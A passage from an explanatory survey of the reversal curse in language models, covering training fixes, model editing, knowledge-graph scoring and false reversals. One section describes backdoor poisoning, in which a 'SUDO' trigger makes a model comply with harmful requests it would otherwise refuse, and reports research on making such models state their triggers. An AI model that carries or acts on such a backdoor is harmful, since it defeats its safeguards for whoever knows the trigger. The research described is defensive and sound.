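| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The simpler network read and produced whole strings at once, with no left-to-right order. Its gap between the two directions was smaller than the transformer's, so Sahasrabudhe concludes that the transformer design itself makes the reverse direction harder. But when the transformer started from GPT-2's weights instead of random ones, the gap almost disappeared with five A's, and with eight the transformer did slightly better in the reverse direction.

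The reverse task also required more memorisation, which may account for part of the gap. There were five A's for each B, so a model going from A to B had to learn to produce 8,000 different strings, while one going from B to A had to learn to produce 40,000. Each model was trained only in the direction it was tested on, so the experiment measures how hard each direction is to learn, not whether learning one also teaches the other.

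These differences affect what extra training could achieve. A model that has learned only that Verdi composed *Aida* needs practice in going from the opera to the composer, which requires no difficult computation. But practice in both directions wouldn't give a model a fast way to factor large numbers.

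## Training methods that teach the reverse direction

Developers could give a model practice in the reverse direction by writing out every fact the other way round, but not by hand for trillions of words. The methods in this table produce extra training text automatically. The examples all start from "Ann is the mother of Bob":

| Method | Training text | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ann is the mother of Bob | Predicting "Bob" from the words before it |
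| Reverse training | Bob of mother the is Ann | Predicting "Ann" from the words before it, including "Bob" |
| Masked training | ___ is the mother of Bob | Predicting "Ann" from the words after it |
| Identity bridge | The mother of Ann's child is Ann | Predicting "Ann" from a question about a mother |
| Adding a model's own conclusions | Bob is the child of Ann | Predicting "Ann" from the words before it, including "Bob" |

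### Reading text backwards

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. The model still predicts the next token, but when "Ann is the mother of Bob" is reversed, Bob comes before Ann. The reversed text doesn't mean that Bob is the mother. Golovneva and colleagues compare it to a second language with a different word order, which the model can easily tell apart from normal English.

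Reversing text word by word scrambles names of more than one word, so "Ann Lee" becomes "Lee Ann". One solution is to detect names with a program and keep them whole. Another is to cut the text into pieces of random length and reverse the order of the pieces, but not the words within them.

The researchers compared these versions on invented pairs of names. The models read every pair in one order and half of them in the other order too, then had to produce the missing reversals:

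| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random pieces of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keeping names whole is not enough when the answer is a description. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the name came first in training, the model was tested on naming the person described, and keeping names whole raised its accuracy from 0% to 90%. When the description came first, the model had to produce the description from the name, and accuracy rose only from 4% to 6%. Keeping random pieces of up to 25 tokens whole, long enough to hold a description, raised accuracy on this second task to 70%.

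A model can also learn the reverse direction too narrowly. In a test with invented biographies, a model whose training included reversed text with names kept whole could give a person's full name 99% of the time from six facts about them, but almost never from the date of birth alone. The name came after all the facts in the reversed text, so the model had learned to predict it from several of them together. It also failed when asked for only the surname, apparently because it could produce the surname only after the first name.

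To measure the cost, Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Some read two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Others read one trillion, either once as written or once in each direction. The celebrity columns show how often at least one of ten attempts was right:

| Training | Parent to celebrity | Celebrity to parent | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
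| Two trillion tokens, as written | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| One trillion tokens, as written | 3.2% | 2.7% | 47.5% |
| One trillion, both directions, some names kept whole | 10.4% | 3.8% | 47.6% |
| One trillion, both directions, random pieces | 6.6% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

If a developer has run out of new text, training on the same text in reverse helps a little even on ordinary tests. If the limit is computing power, training on new text works slightly better on those tests, but worse on reversals. Detecting names takes a lot of computation, so the researchers kept them whole in only 5% of the reversed text and reversed the rest word by word. All the celebrity scores are low because the models were small and were not fine-tuned for the task.

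### Filling in the blanks

Masked training hides part of the text without changing the word order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities with the name first, GLM models trained on next-token prediction never produced the name from the description. When trained to fill in blanks, the 2-billion-parameter model produced the name 88% of the time and the 10-billion-parameter model 74%.

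Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama, a next-token model. During fine-tuning, they hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to about 70%, with no loss in the trained direction. A model trained only this way had trouble ending its answers, so they used ordinary next-token prediction for half of the training steps.

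The benefits were smaller outside this test. Training on ordinary maths problems with blanks raised accuracy on reversed versions, which give the answer and ask for a missing number, from 5.3% to only 6.5%. A Llama model trained to translate phrases from Chinese to English translated 69% of the same phrases correctly in the other direction, compared with 63% after next-token training and 51% with no extra training.

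The method also failed to teach models to produce a description from a name when the description had come first in the training text. Lv and colleagues suspect the reason is that a name can go with too many possible descriptions. Another possible reason is that hiding a few words rarely hides a whole description, so the model gets little practice producing one from the name alone.

### Why hiding a name can help

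Diffusion language models use masked training throughout, learning to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden. They write by filling in a blank text over several steps. Jeon and colleagues point out that masking alone doesn't fully explain how these models learn both directions. Training on "Ann is the mother of Bob" with "Ann" hidden teaches a model to predict "Ann" when "Bob" comes later in the sentence. In "Bob is the child of ___", "Bob" comes earlier, so the model has to transfer what it learned to a different word order.

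They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. The model's score for "Ann" at a hidden position i is:

score(Ann) = Σₖ αᵢₖ × Y(Ann, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, and αᵢₖ is the attention that the hidden position pays to it. Y(Ann, xₖ) measures how strongly that token supports the answer "Ann", and it is the same wherever the token stands. The argument has three steps:

- Training on "___ is the mother of Bob" raises Y(Ann, Bob) and lowers Bob's support for every other answer. The more attention the blank pays to Bob, and the less sure the model already is of Ann, the bigger the change.
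- The reverse question can use the same Y(Ann, Bob), provided the blank also pays attention to Bob when he comes first. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under certain assumptions. For a common way of encoding position and distances of up to 50 tokens, the correlation is at least 0.337.
- A small training step on the original sentence therefore also reduces the error on the reverse question, counting only the part of the step that changes Y.

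The correlation result assumes a particular statistical relationship between the vectors that determine attention. Jeon and colleagues call this assumption an idealisation, not an established property of real models. But they found the patterns the theory predicts in trained one-layer models and in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

In the theory, Y(Ann, Bob) and Y(Bob, Ann) are separate numbers, so a model doesn't have to store the fact as a single two-way link. Masked training raises both numbers because it sometimes hides Ann and sometimes hides Bob. This fits the evidence in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained this way store the two directions separately. In this simple model, Bob's support for Ann doesn't depend on the relation, so it would also count towards the false "Bob is the mother of Ann", a risk covered in the next section.

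### Diffusion models can fail too

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that diffusion models still have trouble with reversal. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts about real people in the form "Bob's parent is Ann", then taught it to answer questions of the form "Bob's parent is whom?" The table shows its accuracy on four kinds of question, before and after they applied their own method, also called DiffER:

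| Question | Direction | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Bob's parent? | Bob to Ann, as in training | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is Bob? | Bob to Ann, as in training | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is Ann? | Ann to Bob | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is Ann's child? | Ann to Bob | 46.7% | 49.8% |

These results are weak evidence that masking fails to teach the reverse direction. "Whose child is Bob?" keeps the trained direction, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on "Who is Ann's child?", so unfamiliar wording seems to have hurt performance at least as much as reversal did. The question training also masked only the answers, so 50 passes through the data trained the model only to go from child to parent.

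A second test, on companies and their chief executives, better separates the effect of wording from the effect of direction. After training on questions that gave the company, LLaDA named the chief executive correctly 83.7% of the time, and 77.8% when the researchers reworded the questions. When they gave the chief executive and asked for the company, it was right less than 0.4% of the time. He et al. attribute this failure to an imbalance in the data, though training on questions in only one direction may also have contributed.

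DiffER makes three changes:

- It hides whole names, so the model can't guess "Lee" from a visible "Ann". Without this, LLaDA sometimes garbled names, as when it turned "Schermerhorn" into "Bhermerhorn".
- It adds facts in the other order, such as "Ann is Bob's parent", with matching questions.
- It adds short deductions with the relation hidden, such as "Bob's parent is Ann. Therefore, Bob is Ann's ___".

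Accuracy on "Who is Ann's child?" rose by only 3 points, and accuracy at naming the company rose to just under 3%. The researchers added reordered facts and deductions for only 200 pairs each, drawn from the same 1,513. If the test included those pairs, learning them directly could account for the whole 3-point gain.

### Statements that add no information

Instead of reversing the text or hiding parts of it, Ma and colleagues add statements that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Ann is Ann". They call these an "identity bridge". Their explanation relies on a tendency of training to settle on simple patterns, which a model with one fact can illustrate. The table shows how strongly each name in a question supports each answer:

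| Name in the question | Support for "Ann" | Support for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, from "The name of Ann is Ann" | 1, from "Ann is the mother of Bob" |
| Bob | x, which no statement sets | 1, from "The name of Bob is Bob" |

Training models like this one tends to produce weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple, repeated patterns. For this table, the norm is √5 (about 2.24) if x is 0, and 2 if x is 1. Training therefore favours x = 1, which also supports Ann as the answer to a question about Bob. Without the identity statements, the only 1 in the table is for the original fact. The norm is then 1 + x for any x of zero or more, so x stays at 0 and the model doesn't learn the reversal.

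Ma and colleagues prove a general version for a one-layer transformer with at least two pairs of names. If the model trains only on facts in one direction, the right name scores no higher on a reverse question than the other names of the same kind. If it also trains on identity statements, the right name scores higher than every other name. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each name has exactly one partner, so the relation is one-to-one.
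- The vector for the inverse relation is the negative of the vector for the original relation, and the vector for "the name of" is zero.
- The model always pays equal attention to the name and the relation.
- The problem that training solves has a single best solution.

The second assumption helps the model a great deal by building in the knowledge that "child of" is the opposite of "mother of". It also excludes symmetric relations such as "married to". Because "married to" is its own inverse, its vector would have to equal its own negative. Only the zero vector does, and using it would make "married to" the same as "the name of".

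Fine-tuning a small Llama 3.2 model on 100 invented couples with the plain version of the identity bridge, which adds statements like "The name of Alice is Alice", did not teach it to reverse the facts. The researchers had to reword the identity statement to mention both relations, as in "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and repeat each original fact six times. The model then answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with 0% without the identity bridge. A test on parents and children gave a similar result.

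The rewording makes it less surprising that the method works. Ma and colleagues are right that the data contains no reversed facts. The sentence "The mother of Ann's child is Ann" doesn't mention Bob, but it gives the model practice in answering a question about a mother with "Ann", which is half of what a reversed fact would teach.

The model could also learn from these sentences to copy whichever name comes after "wife of", and so say that the wife of Bob is Bob. All versions made this mistake almost every time early in training, and the model trained with plain identity statements still made it about 60% of the time at the end. The model also did worse with longer names. It reversed nearly all facts when the "names" were one-token numbers, about half with ordinary two-token names, and only 10% with three-token names. Accuracy fell from 55% to 12% when the researchers halved a training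 setting that keeps weights small.

The statements are true only if the relation is one-to-one. "The mother of Ann's child is Ann" is safe, but "The child of Bob's mother is Bob" is misleading if Bob has a sister. Applying the method to every relation would add false statements to the training data.

### Letting a model write the reversals

Models reverse statements well when the statements are in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues use this ability to expand the training data. Before fine-tuning, they give a language model each training sentence and ask what follows from it by logic and language alone. From "Ann is the mother of Bob", it might infer "Bob is the child of Ann" and "Bob's mother is Ann". They add these conclusions to the original data and fine-tune on the combined set by ordinary next-token prediction.

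A broader version of this method puts the whole training set in the prompt and asks the model to connect one document with the others. The model can then draw conclusions that no single sentence supports. For example, if one document says that Ann is Bob's mother and another says that Bob is Carl's father, the model can add that Ann is Carl's grandmother.

On questions about the invented celebrities, fine-tuning with the added conclusions did about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt. It beat plain fine-tuning on comparisons between made-up things and on syllogisms. In a larger dataset about made-up categories, it often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. It even helped with reworded questions that didn't need a reversal. Questions about a category were still hard when the training data stated only one fact about it.

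Using a language model to write reversed training sentences can in principle avoid invalid reversals, unlike reordering or hiding words, because the model infers what follows from each sentence's meaning. From "all dogs are mammals" it can add "some mammals are dogs" and "anything that is not a mammal is not a dog", while leaving out "all mammals are dogs". From "Ann loves Bob" it can add "Bob is loved by Ann" without adding anything about Bob's feelings. The example prompts that Lampinen and colleagues used follow this principle by changing "taller" to "shorter" when they swap the two things being compared.

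The additions are only as good as the model that writes them. If it wrongly treats a relation as symmetric, fine-tuning will teach the mistake as a fact. A second model could check each addition against its source sentence, but this would take more computing power. The method already uses extra before training starts, especially when the whole training set has to fit in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the method worked with both.

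Splitting documents into separate sentences made the added conclusions more useful. If a fact and its reversal appear in the same document, the model can predict the reversal from the fact earlier in the text, so training does less to store the reversal in its weights. Separating them means the model must recall the fact. This suggests developers should not simply append each reversal to the original sentence.

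### Edits that hold from both ends

Reversal is useful in model editing, which changes particular facts in a model without retraining it. If someone edits a model to change a company's chief executive, the model should name the new executive when asked who runs the company, and name the company when asked what the new executive runs.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested this with false facts, to make sure that the models didn't know them already. For example, they edited a model to believe that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. They also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B:

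| Editing method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact and examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Most methods didn't even make "Paris" a likelier answer to the reverse question, as Berglund and colleagues found with invented celebrities. IKE did much better because the new fact was in the model's prompt, but it still failed on nearly half of the reverse questions, usually by giving the old answer. Reversing an edited fact is harder than reversing a fact about an invented person, since the model has to override what it already learned about London.

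The yes-or-no scores are less reliable because the expected answer is always "yes", so an edit that made the model agree more readily with any statement would raise the score. Xu and colleagues still had a good reason to use only yes-or-no questions for relations such as authorship. If an edit changes who wrote *The Trial*, the question of what the new author wrote could have many correct answers.

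Edits may spread more easily if a model already represents a relation and its inverse in a connected way. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* found that training on a dataset of relations could produce this structure. Changing one fact then also changed its reverse and other facts that followed from it. In models without this structure, the same kind of edit left the reverse fact unchanged. This suggests that part of the solution is in the original training rather than the editing method.

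Another approach is to use diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) examines how these models look up a fact. In the sentence "Ann is the mother of Bob", a next-token model processes "Ann" without access to "is the mother of", because those words come later. Existing editing methods therefore attach a new fact mainly to the name at the start of the sentence. A diffusion model mixes the wording of the relation into whichever name is visible, starting in its first layer. Questions that start from Bob or use different wording therefore reach the fact through different internal states, and an edit that covers only one of these states will miss the others.

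Guo and colleagues designed an editing method that covers many of these states. From one sentence, it produces versions such as "Ann is the mother of ___" and "___ is the mother of Bob", and others that hide part of the relation or add text around the sentence. It then finds one change for each direction that works across all of them. On the test by Xu and colleagues, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream. The models still got the edited statement itself right at least 97.6% of the time. Published editing methods for next-token models gained less than three points on the reverse questions.

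### Pronouns and hidden triggers

Reversal can also help models understand a text. In "Ann called Bob because she was worried", "she" refers to Ann. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to start from "she" and find the earlier phrase it refers to, and also to start from "Ann" and find later phrases that refer to her. Both phrases refer to the same person, so the link is valid in both directions. The method gives more weight to links that appear in both directions, which lets it correct some mistakes. It also needs a separate step to find phrases that don't refer back to anything, since a model trained only on pairs might make up a match for them.

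A use more relevant to safety is getting a model to report what sets off its own behaviour. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In an example from *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), the word "SUDO" makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The model learns in training to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger. A safety team that doesn't know the trigger needs to work backwards by asking the model what would make it behave this way.

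Betley and colleagues (2025) found that even advanced models with a backdoor could not reliably state the trigger that activates it. *From Poisoned to Aware* attributes this failure to the reversal curse. Training on reversed examples helped only in restricted cases. The paper then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the model abruptly began to state its trigger accurately during this stage.

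Here, a safety team wants the model to infer from "the trigger causes the misbehaviour" that the misbehaviour is an effect of the trigger. It doesn't follow that every harmful answer came from the trigger, because a model can also misbehave for other reasons. A model that named its trigger whenever someone showed it a harmful answer would therefore be unreliable for diagnosing the cause.

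## How training for symmetry could teach false inferences

A model trained to recall Ann when given Bob might also answer "Ann" to the wrong question. It should complete "Bob is the child of" with "Ann", but not "Bob is the mother of". Training could cause this false reversal in at least three ways. The added training text might contain false statements, the model might score pairs of things without regard to their order, or it might learn that Ann and Bob are related without learning how.

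### Text that states falsehoods

The most direct mistake is to swap two names and keep the relation. "Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore" becomes "LRT Singapore is part of Nibong LRT Station", and next-token training teaches the model to produce that sentence just as it would teach it to produce a true one. Reverse training avoids this by reversing the relation words too, so the result isn't an English sentence.

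Some methods fall in between, such as those in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that keep parts of a sentence whole or rearrange its units of meaning. Suppose a program cuts a sentence into "Ann", "is the mother of" and "Bob", then reverses the order of the pieces. The result is "Bob is the mother of Ann", which is grammatical but false. Random cuts would only occasionally cause this error, but cuts between units of meaning could cause it in any sentence of this form. A special marker between the pieces would help the model distinguish the reversed text from ordinary English.

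Artificial datasets can also teach reversals that fail in real life. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* treats "brother" as symmetric, so anyone who has a brother is also that person's brother. In the invented families of *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, the inverse of "brother" is always "sister". Each rule is true of its own dataset, but a model that learned the word from either one would infer Sam's sex from "Alex is Sam's brother", which doesn't specify it.

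A false sentence does less harm if the training data labels it as false. Yuan and Vlachos include swapped sentences like the one about LRT Singapore, but label them as contradictions. A developer who used these examples to train a chatbot would have to train it to produce the label, not the false sentence. Common practice helps, because *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* points out that developers often calculate the training loss only on the answer, not on the question.

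### Scores that ignore order

A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, as "older than" might link Ann and Bob. To predict missing facts, some models represent every thing and every relation as a vector and calculate a score for each possible fact. One of them, DistMult, multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the results:

score(s, r, o) = s₁r₁o₁ + s₂r₂o₂ + …

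Here s is the vector of the thing named first, r is that of the relation, and o is that of the other thing. Suppose Ann's vector is (2, 1), Bob's is (1, 3) and the one for "older than" is (4, −1):

| Statement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is older than Bob | 2 × 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) × 3 | 5 |
| Bob is older than Ann | 1 × 4 × 2 + 3 × (−1) × 1 | 5 |

The scores would match whatever numbers we chose, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect a product. In *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017) call this symmetry DistMult's major drawback. They convert scores to probabilities with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 5 would make both statements 99.3% likely. If the training data gives one statement as true and the other as false, the best DistMult can do is rate both at 50%.

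DistMult can't distinguish a valid inverse from a false swap either. If we gave "younger than" the same vector as "older than", "Bob is younger than Ann" would correctly score 5, but "Ann is younger than Bob" would also score 5.

Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, has the same limit. For Ann and Bob it is 0.71 in either order. Yuan and Vlachos point out that this makes it unsuitable for telling symmetric relations from asymmetric ones. The vectors themselves can still encode order, since a model may give "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Ann's mother" quite different vectors. But a single similarity score can't show that "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is a mammal" and not the other way round.

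Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, solved the problem by treating each relation as a rotation. In the simplest version, every person is a point on a circle of radius 1. A statement is true if rotating the first person by the relation's angle lands on the second person. Suppose Ann is at 0°, Bob at 90° and Carl at 180°:

| Statement | Start | Rotation | End | Distance from the other person |
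|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is the parent of Bob | 0° | +90° | 90° | 0 |
| Bob is the parent of Ann | 90° | +90° | 180° | 2 |
| Bob is the child of Ann | 90° | −90° | 0° | 0 |
| Ann is married to Carl | 0° | +180° | 180° | 0 |
| Carl is married to Ann | 180° | +180° | 0° | 0 |

The inverse relation turns by the same angle in the opposite direction. A symmetric relation must return to the start after two turns, so its angle is 0° or 180°. One angle per person is too few in practice, because this example also makes Bob the parent of Carl. Sun and colleagues tried vectors of 125 to 1,000 numbers.

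Relations like "loves", which are mutual for only some pairs, fit less well. If Ann and Bob love each other, applying the rotation for "loves" to Ann twice must return to Ann. The angle must then be 0° or 180°, which makes the relation mutual for every pair. A trained model can therefore only approximate such a relation, and it fits some pairs poorly.

ComplEx also uses complex numbers, but it flips the sign of the imaginary part of the second entity's numbers before multiplying, so swapping the two entities can change the score. RESCAL solves the same problem by giving each relation a full matrix, which takes more memory.

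False reversals can be hard to notice in standard tests of these models. Each test question removes one of the two things from a true fact, and the model ranks all the candidates for the gap. A model therefore has to identify which city is the capital of France, but not what France is the capital of. One popular benchmark rewards reversal, because almost 81% of its test facts follow from a directly linked fact in the training data. This may partly explain why DistMult was among the best-performing models of its time despite its flaw.

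Next-token language models don't calculate scores as DistMult does, and they can learn to reverse facts without treating both directions alike. *Bilinear representation* describes 27 small transformers trained on about 1,000 invented families, half of which had their father and mother facts left out. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. Those with little weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, couldn't work out the missing facts, but some with more weight decay got nearly all of them right.

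The researchers found that one of the successful models represented each relation in a way a matrix could describe. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife". The score can therefore differ between the two directions, while the inverse of each relation can still be derived from its matrix. It is unclear whether large commercial models store relations this way. A developer could recreate DistMult's problem by training a language model to give every sentence the same internal vector as its swapped version.

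### Links that ignore the relation

A model could also learn a link from Bob to Ann that affects every question about Bob. The identity bridge, which adds statements such as "The name of Ann is Ann", shows how this might happen. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, the score of each answer has two parts:

score(answer) = ½ × support from the name + ½ × support from the relation

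The support from "Bob" is the same whichever relation the question contains. Ma and colleagues don't discuss false reversals, but their formula lets us work out what would happen. The table uses two mother-child pairs, Ann and Bob, and Cara and Dan, with weights that meet all the training conditions in the proof. The table leaves out the halves, which don't affect the ranking.

| | Ann | Cara | Bob | Dan |
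|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from "Bob" | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Support from "is the child of" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Support from "is the mother of" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for "Bob is the child of ___" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for "Bob is the mother of ___" | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

"Bob" supports Ann more than Cara in both questions, even though "Ann" is a false answer to one of them. But Ann only comes third in the last row, because "is the mother of" strongly favours children. The preference has to be strong because the identity statements train the model to follow "Ann" with "Ann", and the relation must override this to produce "Bob". The model therefore gives the absurd answer that Bob is the mother of Bob, rather than the false reversal that Bob is the mother of Ann.

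This protection depends on mothers and children being separate groups, as they are in the proof. With "older than", the same person can appear on either side. If Ann is older than Bob but younger than Carl, the relation can't raise or lower support for everyone in Ann's position. If it supported all names equally, Ann would have the most support as the answer to "Bob is older than ___", apart from Bob himself. The proof doesn't cover this case, so this is only a prediction about where false reversals would be most likely. Real models have many layers and can combine a name with a relation before choosing an answer, instead of just adding the support from each.

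The one-layer model that Jeon and colleagues used to explain masked training has a similar weakness, because how much "Bob" contributes to predicting "Ann" doesn't depend on the relation there either. Reverse training carries a related risk. The backwards text "Bob of mother the is Ann" trains a model to predict "Ann" after five words, and the question "Bob is the mother of ___", to which "Ann" is a wrong answer, contains the same five words in a different order. The difference in order may well be enough to keep the model from answering "Ann", but the published tests of reverse training don't include this question.

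The nearest evidence from larger models concerns links between facts, not reversals. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with seven to nine billion parameters on facts about invented people. In one version, the training data gave everyone's home city but the languages of only a fifth of them, and the models had to infer the rest. In other versions, the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages or linked unrelated things, such as sports and music.

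The models learned both kinds of link, with as few as four examples per link. They ranked ten possible answers from 0 (most likely) to 9, so guessing would give an average of 4.5. For real languages, the right answer's average rank was at most 0.13. For the false or arbitrary links, the expected answer's average rank was 2.1 or lower in 18 of the 20 tests.

Huang and colleagues' term for the arbitrary inferences, "hallucinations", is a little harsh. If everyone in the training data who lives in Paris and has a known programming language uses Java, it's reasonable to guess that the next Parisian does too. The experiment does show that models readily learn links whether or not they make sense. Ma and colleagues also prove that, in their simple model, reversing facts with the identity bridge is equivalent to a task like the one in this experiment. A method that relies on such links to produce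 valid reversals could plausibly produce some invalid ones too.

### A direct test for false reversals

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* describes a direct test of whether masked training has this side effect. The researchers compared standard masked training with a version for next-token models. In that version, a copy of each text with blanks came before the full text, so the model had to work out the hidden words as it predicted the full text.

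| Dataset | Valid reversals, filling in blanks | Valid reversals, copy with blanks first | False reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between made-up things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | Not tested |

For the last column, the researchers took a fact such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had the models complete "glon are more dangerous than ___". A model that had learned only that femp and glon go together would have answered "femp", but none did. Comparisons test this well because the same things can appear on either side of "more dangerous than".

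How these models store facts may explain the result. The researchers compared a model's internal state when it recalled a fact with its state when it recalled the reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. A model that learns "glon are less dangerous than femp" as a separate fact doesn't need a general link between the two names that could affect its answers to other questions.

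The zeros are still weaker evidence than they look. The symbol dataset has 1,000 things, 20 relations and 20,000 forward facts, which suggests that each thing has its own answer for each relation. If so, a model given the equivalent of "glon are more dangerous than ___" could recall the answer it had learned for glon without having to reject a false reversal.

The result for comparisons doesn't have this problem, but the models had seen correct reversals of 40% of the training sentences, which may have taught them how to reverse comparisons properly. The test also counted only the model's top answer. In the one-layer model above, Ann is never the top answer to the false question, so this test would have found no false reversals either, even though the link from Bob to Ann persists. A more sensitive test would check whether "femp" had become more likely than other made-up names.

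The researchers also left out the dataset about categories, with facts like "dogs are a type of mammal", because they couldn't construct a comparable false question for it. That is unfortunate, because reversing "all" statements is one of the most common errors in logic.

### Training on both kinds of relation

Developers could also teach models directly which relations reverse. Yuan and Vlachos trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on both symmetric and asymmetric relations. Before training, it judged swapped sentences about as well as a coin toss. Afterwards it scored 100%, even when codes replaced all the names. Different training methods needed different numbers of examples and did different amounts of damage to the model's general ability to judge inferences:

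| Training method | Examples needed | Drop on a general inference test |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on RotatE, fixed vectors for the labels | 48 | 5.8% |
| Score based on RotatE, comparison with similar examples | 64 | 7.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 336 | 11.2% |
| Learned score, comparison with similar examples | 400 | 21.5% |

The perfect scores show that a model can learn that "borders" reverses without concluding that "part of" does too. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100%, so this doesn't require a score that takes order into account, but using one reduced the number of training examples needed and the damage to performance on the general test. Part of that damage may come from the labels, because the general test includes pairs of sentences that neither follow from nor contradict each other, and the training data has none.

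The task was also easier because the dataset has only 14 relations, so a model could memorise the right label for each relation's wording. Forty-eight examples amount to three or four per relation. The main results don't show whether the model could judge a relation it hadn't trained on.

A model can also appear to understand reversal when it has only learned to repeat a name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, extra training on symmetric and inverse family relations, then tested it on prompts about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of ___". Accuracy was between 6% and 8% before the extra training and about 99% after training on 50,000 invented family groups.

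But the right answer was always the other name in the prompt. A model could have done just as well by learning to give the other name whatever the relation, but it would then also have completed "B is the father of ___" with "A". The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test asymmetric relations and that models could solve some questions by shallow matching.

### A cure that broke valid inferences

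Attempts to stop false inferences can make a model reject valid ones. Yuan and Vlachos later examined this problem in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model almost always answered that it followed:

| First statement | Second statement | Expected answer | Model's accuracy |
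|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | Follows | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | Follows | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | Contradicts | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, and Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | Contradicts | 0% |

Yuan and Vlachos tried to correct this with steering, which changes a model's internal state while it answers but not its weights. They calculated the average difference between the model's states when it succeeded and when it failed, then added that difference to its state as it wrote its answer. When they did this only on the two kinds of question it had failed, its accuracy rose to 100%.

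Steering the model on 500 questions of the kinds it had handled well reduced its accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. It called 298 of the valid inferences contradictions, compared with two before. Steering had made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" without improving its reasoning. Raising the score of that answer had the same effect, and steering only the reasoning before the answer did not correct any errors.

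It is unclear whether weaker steering would have worked. According to the paper's text, no strength corrected the missed contradictions without harming valid inferences, but one of its tables lists 100% accuracy at three lower strengths. The study used steering rather than training, and none of its four kinds of question swaps the two things in an asymmetric relation, so it doesn't show that training models to reverse facts causes errors. It is still another reason to test valid inferences as well as invalid ones. The repaired causal models of Joshi and colleagues had a similar problem, since they learned to deny real causal links.

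One of the expected answers is also wrong. Given that Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, the dataset labels "Alice is next to Charlie" a contradiction, but the statements don't settle it. Alice and Charlie are apart if the three sit in a row, and next to each other if they sit around a small table. Yuan and Vlachos designed the dataset to have no undecided cases, yet questions of this type make up 42% of the supposed contradictions in the main test. The model was wrong to answer that the conclusion followed, but training it on these labels would instead teach it to falsely infer that Alice is not next to Charlie.

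### People reverse too much as well

People often reverse associations without being trained to. In experiments on stimulus equivalence, people who learn to choose a particular symbol when they see a picture can usually then choose the picture when they see the symbol. Most other animals find this much harder.

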